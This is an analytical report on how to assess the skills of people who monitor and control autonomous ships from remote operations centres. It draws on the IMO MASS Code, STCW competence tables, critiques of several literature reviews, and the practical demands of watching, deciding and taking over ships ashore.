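# Assessing the competence of people who operate autonomous ships: skills, risk analysis and training

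## Autonomous ships and the people who operate them

The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the code, so far non-mandatory, for cargo ships in May 2026. The definition covers both a ferry-sized cargo ship that steers itself while a crew looks on and a survey craft with nobody on board that a person controls from an office. To make a conventional ship a MASS, the technology has to augment or replace functions that the crew on board would otherwise perform; more automation alone is not enough. This distinction is not sharp, since an ordinary autopilot also replaces a helmsman.

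Every MASS has a human master who is responsible for it at all times. The master may work ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Much of the remaining work can move to a remote operations centre (ROC), where people monitor or control the ship from elsewhere. A person qualified to do that work is a remote operator. In Britain, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework Glossary* (2025) also counts a mobile station or another crewed vessel as a possible ROC.

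Few ships sail without a crew so far, as IMO acknowledged in its announcement of the Code, *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Norway has several of the best-known examples. *Marit*, an all-electric cargo vessel built to cross the Oslofjord uncrewed, still had two people on board in June 2026 while it awaited final approval, according to *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, an article from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. *Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre craft that maps and inspects the seabed, carries no crew. Massterly, a company that runs a ROC, allowed two ships per operator from October 2025. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* (2026) reports that the company began a trial with three ships per operator in February 2026, using the container ship *Yara Birkeland* together with *Marit* and *Therese*.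 All three ships kept their bridge teams.

SINTEF describes three ships that already sail without a chief engineer on board, because one chief engineer ashore looks after all of them. The technology company Kongsberg Maritime lists power management, ballast water and deck machinery among the systems that this engineer can monitor and control. The operators next want approval to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain. Practical experience of navigating cargo ships remotely therefore comes mostly from watches on which somebody on the bridge could still take control.

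### Degrees of autonomy and modes of operation

Much of the research on operators' skills sorts ships by four degrees of autonomy, which IMO drew up before it had a code:

- Degree one: the ship has automated processes and decision support, and seafarers on board operate and control it.
- Degree two: people control the ship from another location, with seafarers on board who can take over.
- Degree three: people control the ship from another location, with no seafarers on board.
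- Degree four: the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The IMO needed the degrees of autonomy to review how its existing conventions would apply to autonomous ships. The marine insurer West P&I explains in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* that the degrees are not mandatory.

The adopted Code has no ship-wide scale of this kind. IMO instead sets modes of operation for each function. Navigation alone has four parts: voyage planning, situational awareness, avoiding collision and grounding, and carrying out the route. Any of them can be autonomous or remotely operated while the others are not, and the arrangement can change between phases of the voyage. For each mode, the owner has to state who or what performs the function, who supervises it, and whether that supervisor is on board or ashore. In *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy* (2026),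 Shahbakhsh argues that a degree makes autonomy look more fixed and hierarchical than it is. This matters in practice for anyone assessing an operator, because "degree three" doesn't specify which of two different jobs the person ashore does, steering the ship or watching a machine steer it.

*Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS* (Kondo, 2026) distinguishes six statuses for ships in MEGURI2040, Japan's programme of autonomous-ship trials. They range from manual steering, through a status in which the system does everything, though it occasionally needs the crew's attention, to a ship with no crew at all. Across this range, the number of people on the bridge falls from two to one to none. A ship's status can change during a voyage as the weather and sea conditions change.

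### The concept of operations and the operational design domain

An assessor can learn which of these jobs an operator has from the concept of operations, which describes how, where and by whom the ship and its automation will be used. IMO provides a model for this document. In it, the owner describes the ship's functions and systems, its modes and limits, the ROC and its communications, the minimum number of people, and the division of tasks between people and machines. A separate task allocation summary, probably the most useful document for deciding what to test, covers that division in normal, abnormal and emergency situations.

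The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a piece of automation is designed to work. It may include the sea area, maximum wind speed and wave height, traffic density, the quality of the communications link, and the equipment faults the system can tolerate. Under the Code, each automated system has its own domain, and the ship as a whole has an "operational envelope". If one system leaves its domain but the ship can still operate within its envelope, the ship is in a degraded state and carries on. If the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that the designers have defined and tested beforehand, such as stopping and holding position, or anchoring.

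These conditions also include the number of ships per operator. In Kondo's outline, a remote team may watch three or four ships only while nearly all of them are in open sea with no other vessels close by. The limits are looser for two ships. The outline leaves the distances blank, so it can help in thinking about workload but cannot yet be applied as a rule. In the Code, IMO warns that where a ROC has approval for operators to control one ship, adding a second may mean reviewing the assumptions behind that approval.

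### An ordinary watch ashore

On a quiet passage, the operator watches while the autonomous navigation system tracks traffic, follows a voyage plan approved by the master, and alters course or speed to keep clear of other ships. In the arrangement that SINTEF and Kongsberg Maritime demonstrated in the Oslofjord in May 2026, the screens show only the most critical information from each ship, so one crew can follow several ships. When a ship runs into difficulty, the crew gets an alert and the screens change to a full picture of that ship. If several ships have trouble at the same time, responsibility passes to another remote crew.

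Besides traffic, IMO expects a remote operator to keep track of the state of the link to the ship, which systems can be controlled, where they are currently being controlled from, and whether conditions on the ship or in the ROC have moved outside the envelope. The link also has a delay, or latency, which the Maritime and Coastguard Agency defines as the time between sending a signal at one end and displaying or receiving it at the other. An operator who forgets this delay will steer by outdated traffic positions.

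ROCs may divide the work by seniority. Kondo describes two levels of remote operator. A Level 1 operator keeps watch, looks for signs of danger, reports them, and steers remotely on instruction. A Level 2 operator decides when to begin an evasive manoeuvre and carries it out. Under this scheme, one remote operator of either level is enough when one officer is on the bridge, but an empty bridge requires one of each.

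### When a person must take over

In a takeover, control passes from the automation to a person on board or ashore. Some takeovers are planned, such as a change of mode before entering port. Others follow an alert. IMO's examples include a critical system that is about to exceed its operational design domain, a failure that removes a backup, and a ship that needs to enter a fallback state or cannot do so. The operator may also override the automation without an alert, but only if they notice it doing something wrong. If the link to shore fails, nobody ashore can take over, and the ship has to reach its fallback state on its own.

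Two provisions of the Code are in tension. The means of override must allow a person to take control immediately, but operators should also have "ample time" and enough information to build situational awareness, which means perceiving what is around the ship, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. IMO does not specify how long "ample" is. An operator who has spent two hours watching screens on which little happens can take control well before understanding the situation, and much of what an assessor needs to know about that operator is how they perform in the interval.

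In Kondo's scenario for a ship with a crew but an empty bridge, the Level 1 and Level 2 operators navigate it together until two officers have reached the bridge. They immediately hand their other ships to another pair of operators. If the ship has no crew, the pair ashore keeps control until the automation can resume. These are planning assumptions for ships of 700 gross tonnage and over, and other companies may organise this differently.

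### How STCW describes a competent officer

Officers on conventional ships qualify under STCW, the international convention and code on training, certification and watchkeeping for seafarers. IMO's *Adoption Of The Seafarers' Training, Certification And Watchkeeping Code* (1995) introduced the present structure, which groups shipboard abilities under seven functions, among them navigation, marine engineering and radiocommunications, and places each ability at a level of responsibility. People at the support level carry out assigned tasks under direction. Officers at the operational level take charge of a watch and keep direct control of the work. At the management level, masters, chief mates and senior engineers make sure others perform every function properly.

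For each function and level a table sets the minimum standard in four columns. IMO's *STCW Code Table A-II/1* (2025) applies to watchkeeping deck officers on ships of at least 500 gross tonnage. Here, in shortened form, is the watchkeeping part of one row, from the function "Navigation at the operational level":

| Competence | Knowledge, understanding and proficiency (KUP) | Methods for demonstrating competence | Criteria for evaluating competence |
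|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain a safe navigational watch | Thorough knowledge of the collision regulations and of watchkeeping principles; use of ships' routeing, reporting procedures and navigational equipment; blind pilotage (navigating by instruments when visibility is poor) | Examination, and assessment of evidence from approved sea service, a training ship, a simulator or laboratory equipment | Hands over and relieves the watch correctly; keeps a proper look-out; recognises lights, shapes and sound signals; monitors traffic, ship and surroundings often enough; keeps proper records; is always clear who is responsible for safe navigation |

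The first column names what the officer must be able to do, and the KUP column lists what lies behind it. The third column tells the assessor where evidence may come from, and the fourth how to judge it. The row contains no pass mark and no time limit. Several of its criteria come down to whether the officer followed "accepted principles and procedures", which works because ships' officers have long agreed on what a proper look-out is. No comparable agreement exists yet on a proper look-out kept through cameras, over a delayed link, for three ships. An assessor can borrow the four columns for remote operators easily enough, but has to find new content for the last one. (How far STCW applies to people ashore is a legal matter, which a later section covers.)

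### Skill, competency and competence

The terms "skill", "competency" and "competence" cause a good deal of confusion in this field. Belabyad, Kontovas and colleagues (2025) distinguish them in *Skills and competencies for operating maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS)*. A skill is a specific, observable ability that people can teach, learn and measure, such as reading a ship's course and speed off a radar display. A competency, such as taking control of a ship in a crossing situation, combines several skills with knowledge and attitudes for use in a particular role. Competence is the overall state of being qualified and able to do the job.

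Writers mix up the terms partly because there is no agreed theory of competency. Belabyad and colleagues cite a 1999 paper in which Hoffmann already complained of inconsistent definitions. Official usage is inconsistent too. The first column of an STCW table is headed "Competence" but lists separate items, which are competencies under the definitions above, and an officer who satisfies the whole table receives a certificate of competency. Belabyad and colleagues distinguish the terms but then present a count of "each skill" in a chart of competencies. A reader comparing two lists should therefore check what each author counted before concluding that they disagree. The distinction also affects testing, because a short exercise can show whether someone has a skill, while a competency needs a realistic scenario, and an assessor judges competence from several kinds of evidence.

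### From a list of skills to a question about risk

Belabyad and colleagues ask which competencies and skills maritime professionals need to operate autonomous ships effectively. Most of the literature addresses some version of this question, usually by producing a list. An assessor can use such a list to identify what operators might need, but not to determine which items matter most on a given ship or what level of competence is sufficient.

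A risk-based assessment starts from harm and the hazards that could cause it. A hazard is a situation that could threaten life, health, property or the environment. Its frequency is how often it is likely to arise, such as once in ten years of a ship's operation, and its severity is how bad the result would be. A safeguard is anything that makes a hazard less likely or less harmful, including training, equipment and procedures. IMO calls much the same thing "mitigation". IMO also expects a risk assessment of the ship's autonomous and remote functions, including those in the ROC.

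The central question is then which failures of skill would lead to harm, and how often. Suppose an operator watching three ships misses an alert about a vessel crossing ahead of one of them. The skills list has an entry for this, probably "situational awareness", and it is the same for every ship, but the risk differs between ships. On *Marit*, as crewed in June 2026, two people on board could still see the other vessel and act. On *Reach Remote 1* nobody is on board, so the automation or the other ship has to catch whatever the operator misses.

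## What systematic reviews and bibliometric studies have found

Most lists of the skills that remote operators need come from reviews of published research. Belabyad and colleagues drew theirs from 67 documents, and several other teams have reviewed much of the same literature. An assessor can use these reviews to check a training plan for obvious gaps. Their usefulness beyond that depends on how the reviewers found and counted the papers.

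### How the methods work

In a systematic review, researchers try to find every study that bears on a stated question, and they record how they searched. They choose databases and search terms, set rules for which studies qualify, remove duplicates, screen titles and abstracts, read the remaining studies in full, and collect the same kinds of information from each. In an ordinary literature review, the author picks the studies, and readers can't tell what the author left out.

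Most reviewers in this field follow PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses), a guideline from medical research. Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021) set out the current version in *The PRISMA 2020 statement*. Its flow diagram shows how many records the reviewers started with and how many they dropped at each stage. According to *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, a review should let readers judge how far to trust and apply its findings, and let other researchers repeat or update it. A team can follow the guideline faithfully and still report a narrow search of weak studies, so Belabyad and colleagues claim too much when they describe PRISMA as "ensuring the quality" of the review process.

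A bibliometric analysis treats publications as data. The researcher exports each paper's title, authors, institutions, journal, year, keywords and citations from a database, and software counts and links these items. The result shows who publishes on a subject and which terms tend to occur together, but not whether the papers are right. *Research on risk, safety, and reliability of autonomous ships* (Chaal, Ren and colleagues, 2023) is a large example. It identified 414 records in Web of Science and 243 in Scopus, two large databases of academic publications, removed 240 duplicates and analysed the remaining 417 papers, which date from 2011 to 2022.

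### How Belabyad and colleagues chose their documents

Belabyad and colleagues searched Scopus and Web of Science for journal articles, conference papers and industry reports from after 2010. They screened the results by title, abstract and keywords, and read the full text when necessary.

Database searches like this one tend to miss industry reports and working papers from IMO meetings, so the team added two less formal methods. One was snowballing, which means following up relevant references in the papers already found. The other was "berry picking", which means moving from one lead to the next and adjusting the search along the way. The team used berry picking to find grey literature (reports and policy papers from outside academic publishing) on Google Scholar and among submissions to IMO. These additions brought in the regulators' own thinking, but they make the review harder to repeat,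 because another team could rerun the database query but could hardly retrace every lead.

The search found 67 documents, the earliest from 2017. The bibliometric analysis covered only the 53 (79%) that are academic papers. Belabyad and colleagues later describe the growing interest in the subject as "balanced between industry and academic contributions", which seems inconsistent with 53 academic papers and 14 other documents.

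Reviewers who follow PRISMA should also explain how they assessed the risk of bias in each study, but Belabyad and colleagues describe no such assessment. A brief remark in a conference paper can therefore count as much in their totals as the main finding of a long interview study.

### Who publishes, and where

The 53 academic papers have 140 authors and appeared in 45 journals, proceedings and other outlets. The *WMU Journal of Maritime Affairs* published four of them, three other journals published two each, and the remaining 43 were spread over 41 outlets. Belabyad and colleagues take this scatter as a sign of a young field that has not yet settled on common concepts and methods.

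Other publications had cited each paper 8.6 times on average. This is close to the 9.7 that Chaal and colleagues report for safety research on autonomous ships, and the average age of the papers in both samples was a little over three years. Citations reflect attention from other researchers, including those who disagree with a paper. A few heavily cited papers can also raise the average when hardly anyone cites the rest.

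Nine of the 53 papers (17%) had authors from more than one country. Belabyad and colleagues call this low, but it is higher than the 10.6% in Chaal and colleagues' sample, so skills research may be somewhat more international than related safety research.

Norway leads in number of papers, total citations and, by a wide margin, average citations per paper. Australia has fewer papers, but other researchers cite them often. *Challenges for the Education and Training of Seafarers* (2024), by researchers at the universities of Split and Ljubljana, reports a similar pattern across 81 papers. Of the 33 countries represented, Norway, South Korea, Australia, Japan, Croatia, Poland and China together supplied 63% of the authors and 52% of the first authors. The researchers counted each author once for every paper, so a country where people write in large teams scores higher than one where they write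 alone.

Belabyad and colleagues note that the countries that lead the research overlap with those that run trials, and that little research comes from developing countries. The literature may therefore reflect the ships, routes and training colleges of a few countries more than the conditions in which many operators will learn and work.

### A check on the growth rate

Belabyad and colleagues report that the number of papers grew by 41.42% a year between 2017 and 2023. Such a rate normally comes from the first and last years alone:

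annual growth = (papers in last year ÷ papers in first year)^(1 ÷ number of yearly steps) − 1

They give the count for 2017 as one paper. Between 2017 and 2023 there are six yearly steps, and 1.4142 multiplied by itself six times is 8. The reported rate therefore matches a rise from one paper to eight. The figure of eight is an inference from the rate, because the authors do not state the 2023 count in their text. They do state that there were 15 papers in 2022. If the calculation stops there, the result is very different:

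- 2017 to 2023: (8 ÷ 1)^(1/6) − 1 = 0.414, or 41.4% a year
- 2017 to 2022: (15 ÷ 1)^(1/5) − 1 = 0.719, or about 72% a year

The growth rate depends just as much on the starting point. If there had been two papers in 2017 instead of one, growth to 2023 would have been about 26% a year, 15 percentage points below the headline figure.

If the inference is right, output fell by almost half in the last year of the sample. The search may have ended before the year did, the databases may have been slow to add new papers, or interest may have dipped. Belabyad and colleagues give no search date that would settle the matter. "Uneven growth from a very small base" would be a safer description than their "exponential growth", because 29 papers remain for the four years from 2018 to 2021, about seven a year, and they themselves point to peaks in 2020 and 2022.

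Annual growth rates for different periods are also hard to compare. Chaal and colleagues report a rate of 43.59% for safety research, almost the same as for the skills papers. Compounded over the eleven years they cover, that rate implies a more than fiftyfold increase, compared with eightfold for the skills papers.

### The map of research themes

Belabyad and colleagues used co-word analysis to see which subjects the 53 papers have in common. The software counts how often two keywords appear in the same paper and groups keywords that often appear together into themes. It then places each theme on a map. The vertical axis shows density, which is how closely the keywords within a theme are linked to one another. High density suggests a well-developed line of research. The horizontal axis shows relevance, which is how strongly the theme is linked to the other themes.

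| | Low relevance | High relevance |
|---|---|---|
| **High density** | Niche themes: well developed, but to one side of the field | Motor themes: well developed and central. Maritime education, autonomous ships and human factors fall here |
| **Low density** | Emerging themes: little developed so far. Artificial intelligence, communication technologies, shore control, remote operations and "hard skills" fall here | Basic themes: important across the field, but little developed |

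Belabyad and colleagues discuss particular themes only in the motor and emerging quadrants. They read the emerging themes as a sign of where research is going. This is plausible for remote operations, given what shipping companies have done since, but a single map is not enough to establish it, because a theme that researchers are abandoning would appear in the same quadrant. Only a comparison of maps from different years would distinguish emerging themes from declining ones.

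The map is also based on little data. The most common keyword, "ships", occurs 15 times, "automation" eight times, and the rest of the top ten four to six times each, so a few papers could substantially change a theme's position on the map. Belabyad and colleagues acknowledge that their word counts give little new insight, because the most frequent words are mostly the ones they searched for.

The most useful finding for anyone assessing remote operators is that, by 2023, researchers had written a good deal about education and human factors in general, but had produced much less research that was connected and well developed on the work done in a remote operations centre (ROC).

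### How many papers name each competency

The team then identified the skills named in the documents and grouped them into eleven competencies under four headings. The table shows in how many papers Belabyad and colleagues found each competency.

| Competency | Heading | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Technical and digital | 43 |
| Communication and collaboration | Interpersonal | 38 |
| Automation and systems | Technical and digital | 30 |
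| Leadership | Interpersonal | 23 |
| Maritime expertise | Operational | 20 |
| Critical thinking | Higher-order thinking | 17 |
| Problem-solving | Higher-order thinking | 17 |
| Engineering | Technical and digital | 16 |
| Adaptability and flexibility | Interpersonal | 15 |
| Safety management | Operational | 15 |
| Remote maritime operations | Operational | 14 |

The column adds up to 248 because a paper can count towards several competencies. Belabyad and colleagues do not make clear whether the counts cover all 67 documents or only the 53 academic papers. Digital competencies appear in 64% of the documents in the first case and 81% of the papers in the second, but the order of the list is the same in both.

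The order depends on how the team divided the competencies. "Digital" covers cybersecurity, data analysis and cloud computing, so a paper on any of these adds to its total, while the three operational competencies are counted separately. A single "operational" category would have between 20 papers, if the same papers name all three, and 49, if no paper names more than one. It could therefore rank anywhere from fifth to first.

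During a takeover, an operator must respond to an alarm, have situational awareness and choose an action under stress, all within a short time. The table places the first of these skills under automation and systems, the second under safety management, and the third under decision-making and problem-solving. It does not show how many papers deal with all three together.

Belabyad and colleagues also classified each skill using a scheme from Le Deist and Winterton, two researchers on vocational training. The scheme distinguishes cognitive skills (knowledge), functional skills (know-how), social skills (attitudes and behaviour) and meta-skills (the ability to learn and reflect). A skill can belong to more than one class, and cognitive and functional skills are the most common. The classification depends on judgement. Belabyad and colleagues classed multi-tasking as a meta-skill, for example,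 but another reader might well have called it functional. They do not report testing whether two people sorting independently would agree.

They also compared their list with draft competency standards that MASSPeople, an international working group, had prepared for operators at the support, operational and management levels. Both lists emphasise technical, operational and managerial skills, but critical thinking and interpersonal skills are more prominent in the review. Some of the difference may be due to wording. "Communication maintenance" in the draft standards is largely about keeping the link to the ship working, while the 38 papers on communication in the review are about people working together.

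### How the other reviews compare

Three reviews from 2024 cover related subjects. The Split and Ljubljana researchers looked at education and training for autonomous ships. In *A human-centred review on maritime autonomous surfaces ships*, Li and Yuen (2024) asked how these ships affect seafarers and how the industry can prepare them. In *Investigating the characteristics of skills and competency frameworks*, Ghosh, Emad and Ravi (2024) looked for research on how to turn the STCW Code into a competency framework, a structured description of the behaviour an employer expects at each level of a job.

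| Review | Search | Sample | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belabyad and colleagues | Scopus, Web of Science, reference lists, grey literature | 67 documents, 53 of them academic | Training should combine traditional seafaring with digital, thinking and interpersonal skills |
| *Challenges for the Education and Training of Seafarers* | Scopus, Web of Science, Google Scholar: 260 records | 81 papers | Curricula, training methods and STCW need revision |
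| Li and Yuen | Scopus on 20 September 2023, plus snowballing: 3,628 records before screening | 113 articles and 10 reports | Some traditional skills become redundant, others carry over, and new ones are needed |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Scopus, Web of Science, PubMed, Google Scholar | 19 papers | No earlier study had compared STCW with a competency framework |

The choice of database can greatly affect how many papers a search finds. The Split and Ljubljana researchers found 141 records in Web of Science and only 49 in Scopus. In Chaal and colleagues' search, nearly all the Scopus records duplicated ones in Web of Science. Li and Yuen used Scopus for their database search, so they may have missed relevant papers, although their broad search terms, which included "human" and "automation", would have brought in more records. They kept about 3% of what they found, so their result depends heavily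 on how they applied their screening rules. The Split and Ljubljana researchers kept 31%, and describe themselves as "quite tolerant" in the last step because they wanted enough papers for the bibliometric analysis.

Some of the reporting is careless. Li and Yuen give their sample as 101 articles in the abstract but as 113 articles and ten reports in the text, and do not explain the difference. *Challenges for the Education and Training of Seafarers* sorts papers into four categories and concludes that research focuses mainly on "maritime law and revision studies", which appears to mean its category of law and review studies. That category has 18 papers, compared with 27 for training methods, 20 for curriculum development, and 16 for surveys and studies of collaboration. The article also says elsewhere that legal questions have received little attention. The counts support an emphasis on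 training methods, and an assessor should rely on them rather than on the stated conclusion.

Ghosh and colleagues have the smallest sample, and much of it concerns other professions, including nurses, family doctors, pharmacists and computing staff. They also left out their own earlier papers, which they treated as existing knowledge. One of these, a review by Ghosh and Emad from the same year, had found no skills and competency framework anywhere in the maritime industry to guide the training of seafarers. The new review adds a more practical criticism, that assessment standards can be open to interpretation. STCW, for example, requires communication during cargo work to be "clear, understood and successful", and two examiners could reasonably disagree about what counts as successful. This criticism may be more useful to someone designing a test than another list of skills, because a test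 also needs a clear standard for judging each skill.

The reviews broadly agree that remote operators need much of what ships' officers already know, together with technical skills for working with automation and non-technical skills such as communication. But the reviews draw on overlapping sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent findings would be. For example, three of them cite *Identifying essential skills and competencies*, for which Emad and Ghosh (2023) interviewed 37 people from different parts of the industry. Belabyad and colleagues cite it when they advise that operators should first learn traditional seafaring, Ghosh and colleagues cite it for much the same point, and Li and Yuen list it among the research on essential competencies.

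The basic complaint has not changed much. Emad, Enshaei and Ghosh (2021), in *Identifying seafarer training needs for operating future autonomous ships*, observed that most discussion concerned the technology, with less attention to training the people who would operate it. Three years later, Li and Yuen wrote that researchers had still not worked out everything the remote operator's job involves, because there had been too few practical tests of MASS.

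### Why a mention is not a measure of risk

A competency may appear in 43 papers because it is essential, new, attractive to research funders, or easy to mention in a list. A skill that every mariner takes for granted may appear less often for that reason. The count does not measure how often a failure of the skill could cause harm or how severe that harm could be. A college that divided its teaching hours in proportion to the table would spend three times as long on digital skills as on remote operations, but nothing in the review justifies that choice, and Belabyad and colleagues do not recommend it.

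*The human element in autonomous shipping*, a later survey by the same group (Belabyad, Kontovas and colleagues, 2025), suggests that a count of papers can differ greatly from expert judgement. The 174 experts surveyed placed operational skills among the top three, whereas the nearest equivalent in the review, remote maritime operations, came last by number of papers.

Some mentions also repeat the same evidence. The documents behind the review include Cicek, Akyuz and Celik's 2019 literature review on future maritime skills. If a paper names a skill and a literature review repeats it, including both in the count records one observation twice. Belabyad and colleagues report no adjustment for this.

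The original evidence is mostly opinion. Besides the 37 interviews, the studies summarised in the survey include an expert workshop and several exercises in which specialists ranked skills. Among the exceptions, one team looked for lessons in incidents with unmanned aircraft, and another compared existing requirements with what a remote operator has to perceive and do. But the reviews offer little evidence from watching operators at work and recording which failures led to danger. Experienced mariners may well be right about what operators need, but few can have spent long controlling cargo ships from ashore, so much of what they say is a forecast.

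Belabyad and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for empirical work to validate their framework. They first suggest large surveys or interviews, which would show how widely people in the industry share the existing opinions. They also recommend detailed job analyses, which would help an assessor more by setting out what an operator does during remote monitoring, system maintenance and emergencies, and what each task requires.

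Another weakness of these four reviews is that they all came before IMO adopted the MASS Code. They used the four degrees of autonomy or drafts of the Code, and could not sort skills by the mode of operation of each function, as an assessor now can. Li and Yuen searched in September 2023, and two of the other reviews appeared in 2024. Belabyad and colleagues' article appeared online in March 2025, and its journal placed it in the first issue of 2026, but the academic papers it analyses end in 2023. A reference dated 2026 therefore leads to papers that are at least three years old.

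Some newer reviews cover questions closer to an assessor's own, though their lists are not necessarily better. Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues reviewed how people and MASS interact. They had found no earlier systematic review of the critical aspects of this interaction. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed research on automation transparency, or how well an operator can see what the automation is doing and why. They looked for unsafe control actions, in which a person does something dangerous or fails to do something necessary, and found them concentrated in handovers of control and in emergencies. This finding comes from literature and does not give an accident rate, but it identifies the moments when an operator's mistake is likely to matter. An assessor can build a test around those moments more easily than around a heading such as "digital competencies".

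## What an operator must be able to do

An operator on watch monitors the ship and its automation, works out what is going on, decides whether to step in, acts, and deals with other people. All of this work changes when the operator moves ashore. The fullest description so far is *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023), a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) under the project name CMOROC.

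### Watching

Officers on a bridge use "ship sense", a feel for the ship's movement and surroundings that comes through the body, the ears and the view from the windows. In *Regulatory Requirements on the Competence of Remote Operator*, Yoshida, Shimizu and colleagues (2020) examined what an operator loses without it. They listed 43 pieces of information that an officer needs and asked serving masters who had also trained cadets where each one comes from. The bridge has no instrument for seven of them: rolling, pitching, swaying from side to side, surging forwards and backwards, visibility, the amount of cloud, and the state of the sky.

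An officer on board notices a heavy roll whatever they are doing. A motion sensor could send the angle of roll ashore, but the operator there would have one more number to check.

Jung and colleagues' interviewees gave other examples. Engineers often notice a failing machine by a change in its sound. Navigators in shallow water judge the effect of the seabed partly by how the ship feels. The crew of one ferry sometimes deliberately let the hull scrape along the fenders while leaving the berth, because they know the wind will catch the ship once it clears the shelter. They do this by camera and by the feel of the contact. Jung and colleagues recommend that ROCs consider sound and touch as well as screens, since putting everything on screens could overload the operator.

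The display also limits what the operator can see. Yoshida and colleagues assumed a 360-degree camera view of 1,500 by 300 pixels, on which an operator could identify a 150-metre ship four nautical miles ahead. If the 1,500 pixels cover the whole circle, each is 0.24 degrees wide. A 150-metre ship seen side-on at that distance spans about 1.2 degrees, or five pixels. An operator might notice five pixels but could hardly tell which way the ship is heading. Newer cameras and links may do much better, so an assessor should look at the actual display before blaming an operator for a late sighting.

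Judging whether the sensors and the link are working properly is largely a new skill. The operator has to know which sensors to distrust in rain or fog, how far off a reading may be, and whether different sources agree. Officers on board already cross-check sources, for example by comparing a satellite position with radar distances and compass bearings. This check is weaker ashore because the camera picture and the instrument readings may all arrive over the same link, and the operator can't look out of the window as an officer on board can.

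Short delays matter less than interruptions. The researchers assumed a video delay of under 0.1 seconds, in which a ship at 12 knots moves about 0.6 metres. They also assumed that the picture would break up for five to ten seconds in every hour and might take 30 seconds to recover fully. In 30 seconds the same ship travels 185 metres, and two such ships meeting head-on get 370 metres closer. The operator must notice at once that the picture is old and have another source of information ready.

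Cyber security on watch relies on the same cross-checking. An attacker who alters a ship's reported position may not trigger an alarm, and the first sign could be a disagreement between the chart and the radar. A navigator needs to recognise this, stop relying on the suspect source and call for help. The CMOROC team gives the separate job of securing the network to a system administrator.

### Understanding

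An ROC receives more data than anyone can read, so software has to combine and filter it. The operator works from the resulting summaries and needs to know what produced them. For instance, one electrical fault can set off a string of alarms in other systems, and an operator who treats each alarm as a separate problem will lose time.

According to Jung and colleagues, operators need to know the automation's goals and present state, anticipate what it will do, and recognise the traffic or weather in which it reaches its limits. A Norwegian regulator interviewed by Emad and Ghosh cited the Boeing 737 Max crashes as a warning of what happens when people do not fully understand a system they are supposed to correct. An Australian regulator thought operators should always be somewhat suspicious of the automation and able to check it.

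How far training can achieve this depends on the system's design. Zhang and colleagues note that complex models such as neural networks can be opaque to the operator and to seafarers nearby. They want systems to display their decisions with the reasons and the alternatives. If a ship alters course with no explanation on the screen and the operator fails to predict the next alteration, the designer may be as much at fault as the operator.

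The loss of ship sense makes ordinary seafaring knowledge more important. An operator who cannot feel the ship roll has to work out from the wind, swell and loading that it is probably rolling. The masters consulted by Yoshida and colleagues considered knowledge of weather, stability and ship handling necessary to recognise how the sea affects a distant ship.

An operator who watches several ships also has to keep track of how each one handles. The ships may have different propellers, rudders and turning behaviour, and switching quickly between them takes effort and can lead to mistakes. People consulted for CMOROC therefore preferred to give one operator sister ships, which are built to the same design. This changes the skill required, so passing a test on three sister ships doesn't show that an operator can watch three different ones.

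### Deciding

An operator's main decision is whether and when to take over. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two ways to supervise a ship. A backup operator continuously assesses the situation and decides whether to take control, while a "passive-control" operator stands by until the system signals that help is needed. The backup operator has to detect a failure that the automation has missed, which is probably harder to test because the examiner cannot start the exercise with an alarm.

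There is also a limit on how long the decision can take. Jung and colleagues use a condition from the European research project AUTOSHIP, which compares two times:

operator's maximum response time ≤ system's response deadline

The response time is how long an operator takes to reach the controls, build situational awareness and be ready to act. The deadline is how soon somebody must respond to keep the ship safe. If an engine's temperature is rising towards a critical value, the deadline might be 20 minutes. If a ship passes too close to a bank or the seabed, the water flow can suddenly push it off course, and the deadline may be under one minute.

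Suppose an operator needs 10 seconds to reach the controls and 55 seconds to understand the situation, or 65 seconds in total. That is fast enough for the engine alarm but too slow for the bank. Better training might shorten the 55 seconds, but a better display, a dedicated operator for narrow waters or a lower speed might also help. An assessor can use the condition to replace "takes over promptly" with a number for each situation. The times given here are only illustrations, and each ship needs its own.

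Operators must also decide which ship to attend to, and judge when a malfunction has become an emergency. The CMOROC team found no clear line between the two and left the judgement to the operator, within the ship's contingency plans. Collision rules apply as they do on any bridge, so an operator still has to work out which rule is relevant, what the other vessel is likely to do and whether the automation's plan is adequate.

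### Acting

Once in control, the operator may have to steer, change speed, berth the ship or drop the anchor. The principles of ship handling still apply, but the operator sees the result of each order on a screen, after delays in both the ship's response and the link. Someone used to feeling a turn begin may give too much rudder before the screen shows any movement.

Many of an operator's actions are indirect, such as changing the destination, speed limit or weather route and leaving the automation to carry out the change. The operator must therefore understand how one setting affects others. For example, increasing speed to recover lost time also leaves less time to respond to crossing traffic.

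Direct control takes up all of a person's attention, so Jung and colleagues rule out berthing one ship while monitoring others. In their example of four ferries that berth at the same time, the ROC needs at least four senior navigators for the manoeuvres and another in reserve, with other people monitoring. Their example of six small container ships is less consistent, because they assume that two ships may berth at once but write that one person can take direct control. Anyone using these examples to set staffing levels should recheck the timetable.

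### Working with others

Remote operators talk to other ships, pilots, traffic services, ports, colleagues in the ROC and sometimes a crew on board. Navigators told the CMOROC team that communicating with other ships is the most mentally demanding part of an open-sea passage, and that misunderstandings are already frequent. Mixing crewed and uncrewed ships could make these misunderstandings worse. A marine engineer interviewed by Emad and Ghosh found communication over a remote link much harder than face to face, and did not think seafarers were always good at it.

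Some of this work involves dividing attention between people. If an alarm sounds while a navigator is berthing a ship, a second person must assess it and tell the navigator only what matters. In a serious emergency, a separate response team may take over at its own control station, so that the emergency does not distract operators watching other ships. If people are on board, responsibility may pass to the crew. An exercise for a single operator cannot test these handovers.

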